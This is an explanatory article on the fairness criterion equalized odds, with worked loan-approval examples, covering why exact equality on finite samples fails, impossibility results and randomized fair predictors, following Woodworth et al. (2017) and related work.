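# Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors from Finite Data: Woodworth et al. (2017) and Equalized Odds

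## Equalized odds and the problem of learning it from data

Equalized odds is a fairness criterion for predictors, the rules that guess an unknown fact about a person from known ones. A predictor meets it when it errs at the same rates in every protected group. If a bank uses a predictor to decide who gets a loan, then among people who would repay, it must wrongly refuse the same share of men as of women, and among people who would default, it must wrongly accept the same share. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed the criterion in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* and studied it for a decision-maker who knows the whole population. In *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017) studied it for predictors learned from a limited number of examples, as all predictors are in practice.

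### A loan example

Let Y be the outcome the bank wants to predict, with Y = 1 if the applicant will repay and Y = 0 if not. X is the set of features on the application form, such as income and existing debts. A is the protected attribute, the group membership on which the bank must not discriminate; here A = 0 for men and A = 1 for women. A predictor uses X, or X and A together, to produce a guess Ŷ about Y, and the bank lends when Ŷ = 1. A rule that leaves out A can still be unfair, because other features can stand in for A. Woodworth and colleagues mention the languages an applicant speaks and the number of people in the household.

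The table sorts 1,000 past applicants into four cells by outcome and group, using invented counts. The bank lent to all of them, so it knows how each loan ended. It now compares two rules it could have used.

| Cell | Applicants | Original rule approves | Rate | Balanced rule approves | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men who repay (Y = 1, A = 0) | 300 | 225 | 75% | 240 | 80% |
| Men who default (Y = 0, A = 0) | 200 | 25 | 12.5% | 60 | 30% |
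| Women who repay (Y = 1, A = 1) | 400 | 360 | 90% | 320 | 80% |
| Women who default (Y = 0, A = 1) | 100 | 40 | 40% | 30 | 30% |

The group rate γ_ya is the share of the cell with outcome y and group a that receives the prediction 1:

γ_ya = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a).

The approval rate among people who repay is the true positive rate, and the approval rate among people who default is the false positive rate. Under the original rule, the true positive rate is 225/300 = 75% for men and 360/400 = 90% for women, so the bank turns away one in four men who would have repaid but only one in ten women who would have. The false positive rate is 12.5% for men and 40% for women.

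Equalized odds is the condition that Ŷ is independent of A given Y. Someone who already knows whether an applicant repays learns nothing more about the applicant's sex from the bank's decision. When Y, A and Ŷ each take only two values, the condition comes down to two equations:

γ_00 = γ_01 and γ_10 = γ_11.

The original rule breaks both. The balanced rule satisfies both, with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 30% in each group. (Hardt and colleagues also define a weaker condition, equal opportunity, which keeps only the equation for people who repay.)

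The balanced rule still approves more women (350 of 500, or 70%) than men (300 of 500, or 60%). Equalized odds permits this because more of the women repay. An older criterion, demographic parity, requires equal approval rates, and Hardt and colleagues objected to it for two reasons. First, a bank could satisfy it by choosing carefully among men and carelessly among women, as long as it approved the same percentage of each. Second, it rules out the perfect predictor, Ŷ = Y, which in the example would approve 60% of men and 80% of women. Equalized odds always allows the perfect predictor, whose true positive rate is 100% and whose false positive rate is zero in both groups. It also allows trivial predictors, which ignore their inputs. For example, a bank that lends to everybody has both rates at 100% for both groups. The difficulty is therefore in meeting the criterion while predicting well.

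### The dispute over equal error rates

The criterion arrived in the middle of a public quarrel about COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found in 2016 that among defendants who did not reoffend, the score marked black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk mark meant about the same chance of reoffending in both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two findings go together. Call the share of approved applicants who repay the predictive value, PPV, and the share of a whole group who repay its base rate, p. With TPR and FPR for the true and false positive rates, Chouldechova's identity rearranges to

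PPV / (1 − PPV) = p / (1 − p) × TPR / FPR.

In the loan example, p/(1 − p) is 1.5 for men and 4 for women, so if both groups have the same TPR and FPR, their predictive values must differ, barring edge cases such as a rule that never approves a defaulter. In the table, 90% of approved applicants in both groups repay under the original rule, but the error rates differ. The balanced rule equalizes the error rates, and 80% of approved men then repay, compared with 91% of approved women. Base rates also differed in the COMPAS data, at 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

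Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. A score can correspond to the same probability in each group and have equal averages across groups, both among people with Y = 1 and among people with Y = 0, only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. According to Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, researchers on educational and employment tests had already run into such conflicts in the 1960s and 1970s. How much these conflicts matter in practice depends on how large a gap between groups is tolerated. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, found that with a small margin of error many models can have nearly equal false positive rates, false negative rates and predictive values, even when base rates differ moderately. Kleinberg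 and colleagues also proved an approximate version of their theorem, but it is restrictive only as the tolerance shrinks towards zero. A tolerance of a few percentage points can leave considerable room for imperfect predictors when base rates differ.

A deeper objection is that unequal error rates need not be a sign of unfair treatment. Suppose the bank knows each applicant's true probability of repaying and lends to everyone above one cutoff. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) point out that the error rates will generally still differ, because they average over everyone in a group, including people far from the cutoff, and the groups have different distributions of risk. To equalize the rates, the bank has to treat equally risky people differently. In the table, switching from the original rule to the balanced one denies loans to 40 women who would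 have repaid them and gives loans to 35 more men who default. In a longer version of the paper, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) simulated a million college applicants and found that a causal version of equalized odds led to a class both less diverse and less well prepared than the college could otherwise have had. They add that the general idea of the critique also applies to approximate constraints.

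Hardt and colleagues accept that equalized odds reduces a lender's profit, and argue that the lender is the right party to bear the loss. In their study of about 300,000 US credit scores, a lender with one cutoff for all races kept 99.3% of the maximum profit, while a lender bound by equalized odds kept 80.2%, because it had to predict as badly for everyone as for the group it predicted worst. That loss gives the lender a reason to find better data on that group. The argument is good where better data exist, but if nothing the lender could measure would make one group's repayments easier to predict, the loss remains, and part of it falls on borrowers who would repay.

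Both sides need the recorded outcomes to be right, especially equalized odds, because it sorts people by Y before comparing them. Suppose the bank's files wrongly list 50 of the 300 repaying men as defaulters, and the balanced rule had approved 40 of those 50. The measured false positive rate for men is then 100/250 = 40%, against 30% for women, so a rule that meets the criterion looks discriminatory. If the bank adjusted the rule until the recorded rates matched, it would make the rule unfair. Hardt and colleagues themselves warned that the measurement of the target may be unreliable or biased. The problem is worst in criminal justice, where records show arrests rather than offences. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so many people recorded as not reoffending may have done so, and perhaps more in one group than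 in the other. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) reports experiments in which models became more unfair as the labels they learned from became more biased, and the true positive rate of the disadvantaged group was especially sensitive to that bias.

### From the population to a sample

Even if the criterion is worth meeting and the labels are sound, the bank has data on only 1,000 past applicants, and it wants to treat future applicants fairly. The population is the probability distribution from which all applicants come, and P_ya is the share of it in the cell with outcome y and group a. The sample S consists of n independent draws from that distribution, of which n_ya land in the cell. Rates on the sample only estimate rates on the population, and the estimate is worst for the smallest cell. If a rule's false positive rate for women is 30% in the population, its rate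 in a sample with 100 women who default will fall between about 21% and 39% in 95% of such samples.

Hardt and colleagues deliberately set this problem aside. They noted that equalized odds depends only on the joint distribution of Ŷ, A and Y, which in the binary case consists of eight probabilities that can be estimated very accurately from a reasonably balanced sample. That reasoning holds for a single predictor fixed in advance, but a learner compares many predictors on the same data and picks the one that looks best, which may look best by chance.

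In learning theory, the hypothesis class H is the set of predictors the learner may choose from, such as all rules of the form "approve if income exceeds t", or all linear rules, which compare a weighted sum of the features with a cutoff. Empirical risk minimization (ERM) means choosing the member of H with the lowest average loss on the sample. If H is rich enough, some member will fit the sample by chance but do badly on new people, which is called overfitting.

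The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures how rich H is. It is the size of the largest set of points that rules in H can label in every possible pattern of yes and no. The class of income cutoffs has VC dimension 1, because a cutoff can be set to approve or refuse any single applicant, but no cutoff approves the poorer of two applicants and refuses the richer. Linear rules on d features have VC dimension d + 1. With high probability, the sample error of every rule in H lies within roughly √(VC(H)/n) of its population error, up to a constant factor. A class with ten times the VC dimension therefore needs about ten times as much data for the same precision.

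Loss is the penalty for a wrong prediction. The 0-1 loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, so its average is the error rate, which is 18% for the original rule in the table and 23% for the balanced one. Because it jumps suddenly between 0 and 1, it is very hard to minimize by computer for most interesting classes of predictors. Practitioners often let the predictor output a real number r, code the outcomes as +1 and −1, and use the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − Yr), or the squared loss, (r − Y)². For someone who repays, a low-confidence score of 0.3 gives a hinge loss of 0.7 and a squared loss of 0.49, while an overconfident score of 3 gives a hinge loss of 0 and a squared loss of 4. Both losses are convex, or bowl-shaped, so when the predictor is linear, an algorithm that keeps reducing the loss does not get stuck in a false minimum. The Bayes optimal predictor has the lowest expected loss on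 the population, with no restriction on its form. Under the 0-1 loss, it approves an applicant when repayment is more likely than not, given X and A.

A randomized predictor can give the same person either answer, each with a fixed probability. A bank that approves every applicant with probability 60% satisfies equalized odds, but it does so without using any information about them. Adding a little randomness to a useful rule lets the bank adjust its true and false positive rates. If it randomly refuses one in nine of the women the original rule approves, their true positive rate drops from 90% to 80% and their false positive rate from 40% to about 36%.

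### The question Woodworth and colleagues added

Nathan Srebro is an author of both the 2016 and the 2017 paper, and the later one addresses a problem the earlier one left out. Given a finite training set and a class H of predictors, the learner must find a predictor that is as close to non-discriminatory as possible on the population, and whose population loss is close to that of the best non-discriminatory predictor in H. This extends agnostic learning, in which the learner only has to do nearly as well as the best rule in H, however poor that rule may be. Here the learner must also estimate the fairness constraint from the same limited data it uses to estimate the loss.

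Woodworth and colleagues found that requiring exactly equal rates on a sample typically leaves only constant or perfect predictors, so they instead limited the gap between the groups' rates to α. They showed that post hoc correction, which Hardt and colleagues had recommended for adjusting a finished predictor, can do no better than a coin flip even when a nearly perfect fair predictor exists. Training under a fairness limit does better, but the unfairness that remains on new people can grow with the complexity of the hypothesis class H. A two-step procedure, which trains under the limit on half the data and corrects the predictor on the other half, removes that dependence and is statistically optimal up to constant factors. But it is computationally intractable for almost any interesting class. Under a standard hardness assumption, the problem stays intractable for linear predictors with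 the hinge loss, even if only the sign of the score has to be fair. They therefore proposed equalized correlations, a weaker condition on covariances that a learner can enforce efficiently.

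## Why exact equality on a sample leaves almost only trivial predictors

The simplest way to bring equalized odds into training is to demand it on the sample. The learner cannot see the population rates γ_ya, but it can compute the sample rates,

γ^S_ya = (people in the cell who receive the prediction 1) / n_ya,

and accept only predictors with γ^S_00 = γ^S_01 and γ^S_10 = γ^S_11. Woodworth and colleagues gave two reasons against doing so. Usually hardly any useful predictor can satisfy the equations, and a predictor that does satisfy them is almost certainly still somewhat unfair on the population. The first reason comes from the arithmetic of fractions and the second from the randomness of sampling, so a remedy for one need not help with the other.

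### Which rates two cells can share

In the paper's example, one group has two people with a given outcome and the other has three. Suppose these are the two men and three women in the bank's sample who repay. A rule that gives each person a definite yes or no can approve none, one or both of the men, so their true positive rate is 0, 1/2 or 1. For the women it is 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. The two rates can be equal only at 0 or 1, so the bank must refuse all five people or approve all five.

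If one group also has two defaulters and the other has three, the same holds for them, and only four patterns of decisions remain. The bank can approve everyone, refuse everyone, approve exactly the people who repay, or approve exactly the people who default. Woodworth and colleagues list the first three, which are the two constant predictors and the perfect one. The fourth is wrong about everyone but also satisfies the equations, because its true positive rate is 0 and its false positive rate is 1 in both groups.

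To count the shared rates in general, let m and n be the two cell counts and d their greatest common divisor. Suppose the rule approves k of the m men and l of the n women at equal rates, so that k/m = l/n, or kn = lm. Dividing by d gives k(n/d) = l(m/d). Since n/d and m/d have no common factor, m/d must divide k, so the shared rate k/m is a multiple of 1/d. A rule can achieve every such multiple from 0 to 1, so there are d + 1 possible shared rates, namely 0, 1/d, 2/d and so on up to 1.

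With 40 men and 60 women, d is 20, and the bank can choose from 21 shared rates, from 0% to 100% in steps of 5%. If one more woman joins the sample, the counts are 40 and 61, d is 1, and only 0% and 100% remain.

So the conclusion that only constant, perfect or perfectly wrong predictors are possible depends on the counts. Woodworth and colleagues wrote that matching is "typically not feasible" for non-trivial predictors when the two counts differ. That condition is not quite right, since 40 and 60 differ but still share 21 rates, but "typically" is fairly accurate. Two large whole numbers picked at random have no common factor above 1 about 61% of the time, and have a common factor of 10 or more only about 6% of the time. If the two groups' counts of repayers and of defaulters behave like independent random numbers, then in about 85% of samples at least one of these two pairs of counts has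 no common factor above 1. The bank must then give the same answer to everyone with the outcome that pair counts. If the other pair has a large common factor, some imperfect but useful rules remain, such as one that approves every repayer in the sample and 30% of the defaulters in each group.

The balanced rule in the loan example could match exactly because the invented counts were round. The greatest common divisor of 300 and 400 repayers is 100, as is that of 200 and 100 defaulters. With 301 men who repay, the greatest common divisor for repayers drops to 1. If the bank approved 241 of these men, or 80.07%, and 80% of the women who repay, the rule would fail by 0.07 percentage points.

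Even the count of d + 1 is an upper limit, because it assumes that the bank can approve any set of people, which the rules in the hypothesis class H may not allow. Suppose H contains only income cutoffs. A cutoff approves 30 of the 40 men who repay if it falls between the 30th and 31st highest incomes among them. The same cutoff must then happen to approve exactly 45 of the 60 women who repay, and it must also give equal approval rates for male and female defaulters.

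If the bank drops one of the 61 women from the sample to get back to 60, whether a rule satisfies exact equality can depend on which woman it drops. Suppose a rule approves 32 of the 40 men and 48 of the 61 women. If the bank drops a woman the rule refuses, the women's rate becomes 48/60, or 80%, which matches the men's. If it drops a woman the rule approves, the rate becomes 47/60 and the rule fails. The rule treats future applicants the same way in both cases.

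### Fair predictors usually fail the test

Exact equality also excludes rules that really are fair. Suppose a rule approves 80% of repayers in each group of the population. In a sample with 40 men and 60 women who repay, the numbers K and L that it approves vary by chance, each following a binomial distribution. The two rates coincide only if K = 2j and L = 3j for the same whole number j, so the chance of a match is

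Σ P(K = 2j) P(L = 3j), summed over j from 0 to 20,

which is about 4.1%. The fair rule fails the other 96% of the time. With 61 women, the rates match only if the rule approves all 101 people or none of them. The chance of that is essentially 0.8¹⁰¹, or about one in six billion.

| Men and women who repay | Greatest common divisor | Shared rates | Chance that a fair rule with a true rate of 80% matches exactly |
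|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 1 | 2 | 33% |
| 40 and 60 | 20 | 21 | 4.1% |
| 40 and 61 | 1 | 2 | 0.00000002% |
| 300 and 400 | 100 | 101 | 1.1% |
| 4,000 and 6,000 | 2,000 | 2,001 | 0.4% |

These chances are for one equation, but equalized odds has two. Even if the balanced rule were fair on the population, with rates of 80% and 30%, it would satisfy both equations in only about one in 2,600 samples with the loan example's cell counts.

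With more data, a learner that requires exact equality is less likely to accept a fair rule. When the cells grow from 40 and 60 examples to 4,000 and 6,000, the average gap between the rule's two sample rates shrinks from about 6.5 percentage points to about 0.65, so the learner can estimate the rule's fairness much more accurately. But the rates can also take many more values, which makes a gap of exactly zero ten times less likely.

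Even a fair rule has an average gap above zero, because chance differences in either direction count as unfairness. The same effect can mislead auditors who compare a model's performance across many groups. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) proposes a corrected estimate of how much performance varies between groups, intended especially for cases where some groups are small. On a real dataset, differences that were statistically significant under the usual estimators were no longer significant after the correction.

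Exact equality is easiest to achieve when there are few people with each outcome in each group, but such small samples also provide the least information about fairness. With one repayer in each group, each true positive rate can only be 0 or 1, so the rates match in two of the four possible combinations. In *Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance*, Brzezinski, Stachowiak and colleagues (2024) listed all 553,270,671 ways to divide 56 people by group, outcome and prediction. They found that true positive rates are exactly equal in a larger share of these possibilities when few people have the positive outcome. They counted every possibility as equally likely, which is not true of real predictors, so these shares do not predict how often real predictors will achieve equality. But when they trained six standard kinds of classifier on census data about income,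 the measured gap in true positive rates was also unstable where positives were scarce.

All of these difficulties come from requiring a gap of exactly zero. With 40 men and 61 women, a bank that can freely choose whom to approve can always bring the women's rate within 1/122, or 0.8 percentage points, of the men's. A tolerance of one point would therefore remove the arithmetical obstacle. At this sample size, though, fair rules show gaps of several points by chance, so most of them would still fail. The learner therefore has to choose the permitted gap, α, to suit the amount of data.

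### Equal sample rates do not make a predictor fair

A rule that passes may still be unfair. A rule that approves 75% of the men who repay and 85% of the women who repay is clearly unfair on the population. In samples with 40 and 60 repayers, its two rates match exactly about 2% of the time, compared with 4% for the fair rule. If the bank knows it has one of these two rules, an exact match only doubles the odds that it has the fair one.

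Out of 1,000 rules with this ten-point gap, about 20 on average would show equal true positive rates in the sample by chance. A learner that picks the most accurate of the rules that pass cannot distinguish these 20 from the fair ones.

A larger sample narrows the range of plausible gaps, but never to zero, because a small enough gap has practically no effect on what the bank observes. Woodworth and colleagues conclude that nobody can be certain from a sample that a predictor is non-discriminatory, and that learning an exactly non-discriminatory one from finite data is impossible. *Neyman-Pearson and equal opportunity* (2023) gives the same reason for asking only for approximate equality. The impossibility claim is right for useful predictors when the sample is the learner's only evidence, but it is too strong if read literally. A trivial predictor is exactly fair on every population, and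 the bank needs no data to know it. The bank may also have knowledge from outside the sample. If it knew for certain that the features X were independent of sex given repayment, it would know that every rule based on X alone is exactly fair.

An experiment in *FRAPPE* (2023) shows that equality on the training data does not guarantee equality on test data. It used MinDiff, a training method that adds a penalty for differences between groups to the ordinary loss, on the Adult dataset of US census records. When group membership was available for many people, the gap in false positive rates was low on both training and test data. When it was available for only 0.1% of the training records, the gap soon vanished on the training data but kept growing on the test data as training continued.

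### A perfect predictor may only have memorized the sample

The only remaining predictor that seems desirable is the perfect one, meaning one that is right about everyone in the sample. It satisfies the equations exactly, whatever the cell counts, and a rich enough hypothesis class always contains one unless two people with identical features have different outcomes. But its errors on new people may still fall mostly on one group.

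Veldanda, Brugere and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime*, found that a neural network can have no gap between groups on its training data and still have a large one on new data. They trained networks of different sizes on 162,770 photographs of celebrities to predict whether the person was blond. Only 6% of the blond people were men, and ordinary networks missed blond men far more often than blond women. They used MinDiff to penalize the gap in false negative rates, which is the same size as the gap in true positive rates. A network large enough to memorize the training photographs reached zero loss after about 20,000 steps. Its training gap was then also zero, so the penalty had nothing left to reduce. On test photographs, the largest network had a gap of 42.5 percentage points without the penalty and 41.6 points with the strongest penalty.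 In the smallest network they reported, which could not memorize the data, the strongest penalty reduced the gap from 48.8 points to 37.1.

The result of the paper's argument therefore depends on what H contains. If no rule in H fits the sample perfectly and the cell counts have no common factor, exact equality forces the learner to choose a useless predictor. If H does contain a rule that fits perfectly, the learner can choose it and satisfy the constraint without regard for fairness. Allowing a tolerance does not help in that case, because the sample gap is already zero.

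### Randomized predictors escape only the arithmetic

The counting argument assumes that each person gets a definite yes or no. For a randomized predictor, Woodworth and colleagues define the sample rate as the average approval probability over the cell. That average can be any number between 0 and 1, no matter how many people are in the cell.

Suppose a rule approves 30 of 40 men who repay, or 75%, and 55 of 61 women who repay, or 90.2%. With these group sizes, a rule without randomness can equalize the two rates only at 0 or 1. But if the bank refuses each approved woman at random with a probability of about 16.8%, the expected number of approved women who repay drops to 45.75, which is 75% of 61. To equalize false positive rates too, the bank can set two approval probabilities in each group, one for people the original rule approves and one for those it refuses. It can always equalize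 both kinds of rates this way, though sometimes only by ignoring the original rule altogether.

Randomizing can also help when the bank knows the whole population. *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (Agarwal and Deshpande, 2022) shows this with a small example about demographic parity, which requires equal approval rates. Two groups are equally large. Everyone in the first group looks the same on paper, and three quarters of them repay. Half of the second group looks like that too, but only half of those people repay, and the rest of the group never does. Without randomness, the bank must treat everyone in the first group alike, so demographic parity forces it to approve all applicants or none. Either way, it is wrong about half of them. If it instead approves a random half of the first group and the half of the second that looks like the first, it is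 wrong about only three eighths. Under equalized odds, this population allows only trivial predictors, even with randomization and unlimited data. *Attainability and Optimality* (2022) finds a similar difference for equalized odds in general: deterministic predictors can meet it only under a specific condition, while randomized ones can under mild assumptions.

The lottery matches only the expected rates, however, because the bank cannot approve 45.75 women. It might approve 45 of the 61 (73.8%) or 46 (75.4%). Social Foundations, in the software tutorial *Achieving equalized odds on synthetic data*, tells users to expect such variation on small datasets. With a lottery, the same applicant might also get a different answer on another day, which Agarwal and Deshpande mention as a practical limitation. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) got different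 results from otherwise identical runs of ThresholdOptimizer, a correction method in the open-source toolkit Fairlearn, until fixing the seed of its random number generator.

Randomization does not resolve the second half of the argument, because the bank computes its probabilities from the sample. Suppose the original rule's true positive rates on the population are 78% for men and 88% for women, close to the 75% and 90.2% in the sample. If the bank refuses 16.8% of approved women at random, the women's rate on the population falls to 73.2%. The men's rate stays at 78%, so a rule that matched exactly on the sample leaves women almost five points behind on the population. Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer shows the same pattern. It sets a separate cutoff for each group and interpolates between cutoffs to make the groups match exactly. In Fairlearn's example with data on reoffending, the rates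 match on the training data but differ slightly on the test data, which Fairlearn attributes to the randomized predictions and slight differences between the two datasets.

A correction fitted to noise can make a nearly fair predictor worse. Narla applied ThresholdOptimizer to models for lending, criminal justice, education and other fields, fitting the cutoffs on the training data. Where approval rates had differed by more than 20 percentage points between groups, the correction reduced the disparity in 9 of 14 cases. It increased the disparity in 3 of the 4 cases where the rates had differed by less than five points. Four cases are too few to establish a rate, but sampling error would be expected to produce this result, because when the true gap is small, most of the gap that the method removes is due to chance. The five failures among the large gaps were also related to limited data, since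 each became an improvement when Narla either left out very small groups or fitted the cutoffs on data not used to train the model.

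## When no useful fair predictor exists even with unlimited data

Even if the bank had unlimited data and knew exactly how the features are distributed in every cell, equalized odds might still exclude every useful predictor. Cell counts and their common divisors would no longer matter, and a fair rule could no longer look unfair by chance, but the obstacle can lie in the population itself. Woodworth and colleagues note briefly that for many distributions and hypothesis classes there may be no deterministic fair predictor except a constant one.

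### Features too coarse to match

Tang and Zhang, in *Attainability and Optimality*, give a small example, which translates easily into loans. Of 1,000 applicants, 400 men and 100 women repay, while 200 men and 300 women default. The bank knows only each applicant's sex and whether the applicant has a guarantor. Among men, 60% of those who repay and 40% of those who default have one. Among women, the figures are 20% and 70%. A deterministic rule has four options in each group:

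| Whom the bank approves | Men: true positive rate, false positive rate | Women: true positive rate, false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| Those with a guarantor | 60%, 40% | 20%, 70% |
| Those without a guarantor | 40%, 60% | 80%, 30% |
| Everybody | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |

A fair rule needs the same true and false positive rates for men and women, so the bank must approve everybody or nobody, and either decision is correct for about half of the applicants. Approving men with a guarantor and women without one is correct for about 65% of applicants, but the true positive rates differ by 20 percentage points. No other non-constant rule has a smaller gap. In a variant where 80% of repaying men and 30% of defaulting men have a guarantor, the same rule is exactly fair, but Tang and Zhang see no reason to expect such a coincidence.

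They also give a general condition for a deterministic classifier f(a, x) to satisfy equalized odds. For each outcome y and each prediction ŷ, the sum

Σ P(X = x | A = a, Y = y), over all x with f(a, x) = ŷ,

must be the same in every group a. For ŷ = 1 this sum is just the group rate γ_ya, so the condition is equalized odds written in terms of features. Tang and Zhang add that each prediction must occur in every group. Taken literally, this excludes constant predictors, although they do satisfy equalized odds. Unless X is independent of A given Y and the rule uses only X, Tang and Zhang argue, a rule chosen for accuracy will generally violate the condition.

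Their argument is convincing when there are few distinct kinds of applicant, or when the hypothesis class is narrow. It is weaker when the bank has a continuous feature and can use any rule, because deterministic rules can then reach every pair of rates that randomized ones can. For example, if the bank records incomes to the cent, it can approve almost any fraction of a group by looking at the last digits. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (2024) shows that the best fair classifier may need randomness when a positive share of people lie exactly on its decision boundary. *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) breaks such ties by adding small random perturbations to the estimated risks.

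### Scores that must match at every threshold

Equalized odds is harder to satisfy when the predictor outputs a real-valued score R. The scores of people who repay must have the same distribution in both groups, and so must the scores of people who default. As Woodworth and colleagues point out, this means the true and false positive rates must match at every threshold. Suppose the scores of men and women who repay are both normally distributed around 600, with a standard deviation of 50 for men and 100 for women. At a threshold of 600, the bank approves half of the men and half of the women who repay, but at 700 it approves 2% of these men and 16% of these women.

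A linear score has only a few weights to adjust, but it must satisfy an equation at every threshold. Woodworth and colleagues therefore remark that a non-constant fair linear score requires "a relatively special distribution", even if the rates only have to match approximately. They don't prove this, but Tang and Zhang prove a version for exact fairness in a simple model:

X = qA + E_X,  H = bA + E_H,  Y = cX + dH + E_Y.

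Here A could be an ethnic group's share of the population in the applicant's district, X the applicant's income, H family wealth (which the bank cannot see), and Y the amount repaid. The attribute A and the three noise terms are mutually independent. The bank uses a score R = uA + vX, with v ≠ 0. Let E = E_Y + dE_H be the combined noise in Y. Tang and Zhang assume that income affects repayment (c ≠ 0), that A and Y are related (qc + bd ≠ 0), and that E_X and E have smooth densities that are positive everywhere. Unless both E_X and E are Gaussian, no score of this form satisfies equalized odds.

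The proof uses the logarithm of the joint density of A, R and Y. If A and R are independent given Y, this logarithm splits into a part without R and a part without A, so its mixed derivative in A and R is zero. The terms from E_X and E in that derivative must therefore cancel. Only the term from E involves Y, so that term can't vary with Y. The log density of E must then be quadratic, which makes E Gaussian, and the cancellation forces E_X to be Gaussian too.

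If both are Gaussian, there is exactly one fair linear score, up to scale:

u/v = (bcd·σ²_X − q·σ²_E) / (c²·σ²_X + σ²_E),

where σ²_X and σ²_E are the variances of E_X and E. With q = 0.7, b = 0.6, c = 0.9, d = 0.6 and both variances equal to 1, the fair score is X − 0.21A.

The proof takes a derivative in A, so it covers only continuous attributes. For a two-valued attribute such as sex, the same reasoning works with differences in place of the derivative, but it also allows an equally special exception, in which the noise is Gaussian apart from a periodic ripple of exactly the right wavelength.

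### What randomized predictors can achieve

In the guarantor example, the bank can satisfy equalized odds by using a lottery for women. It approves men only if they have a guarantor, and approves women with probability 28% if they have a guarantor and 68% if they do not. The women's true positive rate is then 0.2 × 0.28 + 0.8 × 0.68 = 60%, and their false positive rate is 0.7 × 0.28 + 0.3 × 0.68 = 40%, the same as the men's. The bank is right about 60% of applicants on average, which is the most that any fair rule can achieve here.

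Tang and Zhang prove a general version by plotting each group's false and true positive rates as a point. By randomizing the answers of an existing classifier, the bank can reach any point in a parallelogram with corners at (0, 0), (1, 1), the classifier's point, and the point for its reversed answers. If the two rates differ within each group, each parallelogram includes a strip on both sides of the diagonal where the two rates are equal. The parallelograms for men and women therefore overlap away from the diagonal, and any point in that overlap gives a fair predictor that is related to the outcome.

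Woodworth et al. state this theorem for any non-trivial classifier, but the proof requires the true and false positive rates to differ in every group. This condition can fail even in their own example. The most accurate rule there approves all men and refuses all women, and is correct for 70% of applicants. Both rates are 100% for men and 0% for women, so no randomized rule based only on sex and this rule's answers can be both fair and informative. To do better, the bank must use the information about guarantors again.

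A useful fair predictor can exist only if the features help predict repayment within each group. If they don't help for men, every rule's true positive rate equals its false positive rate for men, and equalized odds then requires the same for women. This is why only trivial predictors are fair in Agarwal and Deshpande's example, in which everyone in one group has identical features.

Tang and Zhang also tested the guarantor example with samples of 500. Ordinary logistic regression was right 71% of the time, with a 100-point gap between groups. A deterministic fairness method was right 55% of the time with a 34-point gap, and a randomized one 54% of the time with a 3-point gap. This comparison may be unfavourable to deterministic rules, because a linear classifier without an interaction term cannot approve men with a guarantor and women without one.

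For continuous outcomes, Tang and Zhang's evidence is weaker. The last step of their proof rescales the predictor by a factor that can differ between applicants, which may undo the equality between groups. In simulations with non-Gaussian noise, randomized networks passed a statistical test of equalized odds in 17 of 20 runs, compared with 1 of 20 for deterministic networks with similar error. But passing the test does not prove fairness, and both kinds of network had roughly 15 to 20 times the squared error of a model trained without regard to fairness.

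### The objection to deciding by chance

Tang and Zhang worry that an applicant who loses the lottery could ask the bank to run the model again until it approves the loan. A woman with a 28% chance of approval on each run would have an 81% chance of at least one approval in five runs. If everyone kept trying, the lottery would become a deterministic rule, and generally an unfair one. The bank can prevent this by drawing once for each applicant and keeping the result. It is harder to answer their broader concern that equalized odds constrains only group averages, while each applicant has to live with one decision. In the guarantor example, the lottery applies to every woman but to no men.

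*On the incompatibility of accuracy and equal opportunity* (Pinzón, Palamidessi and colleagues, 2023) argues that randomness is sometimes the only fair way to distribute something indivisible, citing the US Diversity Visa programme and Beijing's lottery for car licence plates. These examples give only limited support to the bank's lottery, because they ration a scarce supply, whereas the bank would give men and women with the same paperwork different odds to equalize error rates.

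Equal opportunity, which equalizes only true positive rates, requires less randomness. Agarwal and Deshpande's analysis implies that the most accurate rule satisfying it needs a lottery for at most one kind of applicant in each group. But removing randomness can make a rule less fair to similar individuals. *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (2022) studies this problem when a finite family of deterministic classifiers replaces a randomized one. If one of k classifiers is picked at random, some nearly identical people must have approval probabilities that differ by at least about 1/k. A single deterministic rule can give two such people opposite answers with certainty. Deciding by the last digits of applicants' incomes would be as arbitrary as a lottery and harder to notice.

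### When fairness costs all the accuracy

Pinzón and colleagues proved that for any feature space with at least two points, there is a population on which no predictor satisfying equal opportunity is more accurate than the best constant predictor, even if it is randomized or uses the protected attribute. The theorem applies to populations where the features do not fully determine the outcome. If they did, a perfect predictor would exist and would be fair. Equalized odds requires equal opportunity, so the result holds for equalized odds too.

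One of their examples, scaled to 800 loan applicants, shows how this happens:

| Applicants | Number | Repay |
|---|---|---|
| Men with low income | 300 | 135 (45%) |
| Men with high income | 100 | 75 (75%) |
| Women with low income | 200 | 150 (75%) |
| Women with high income | 200 | 160 (80%) |

Approving everyone is the right decision for 520 of the 800 applicants, or 65%. Without a fairness constraint, the bank would refuse the 300 low-income men and be right for 550. If it refuses 100 of these men at random, it avoids 55 defaults and loses 45 good borrowers, a gain of 10 correct decisions. But the men's true positive rate falls by 45/210, or 21 points. To lower the women's rate by the same amount, the bank must refuse about 66 women who would repay. Even if it refuses only low-income women, it avoids just 22 defaults, a loss of 44 correct decisions. This loss exceeds the gain of 10 from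 refusing the men, so approving everyone is the most accurate fair rule.

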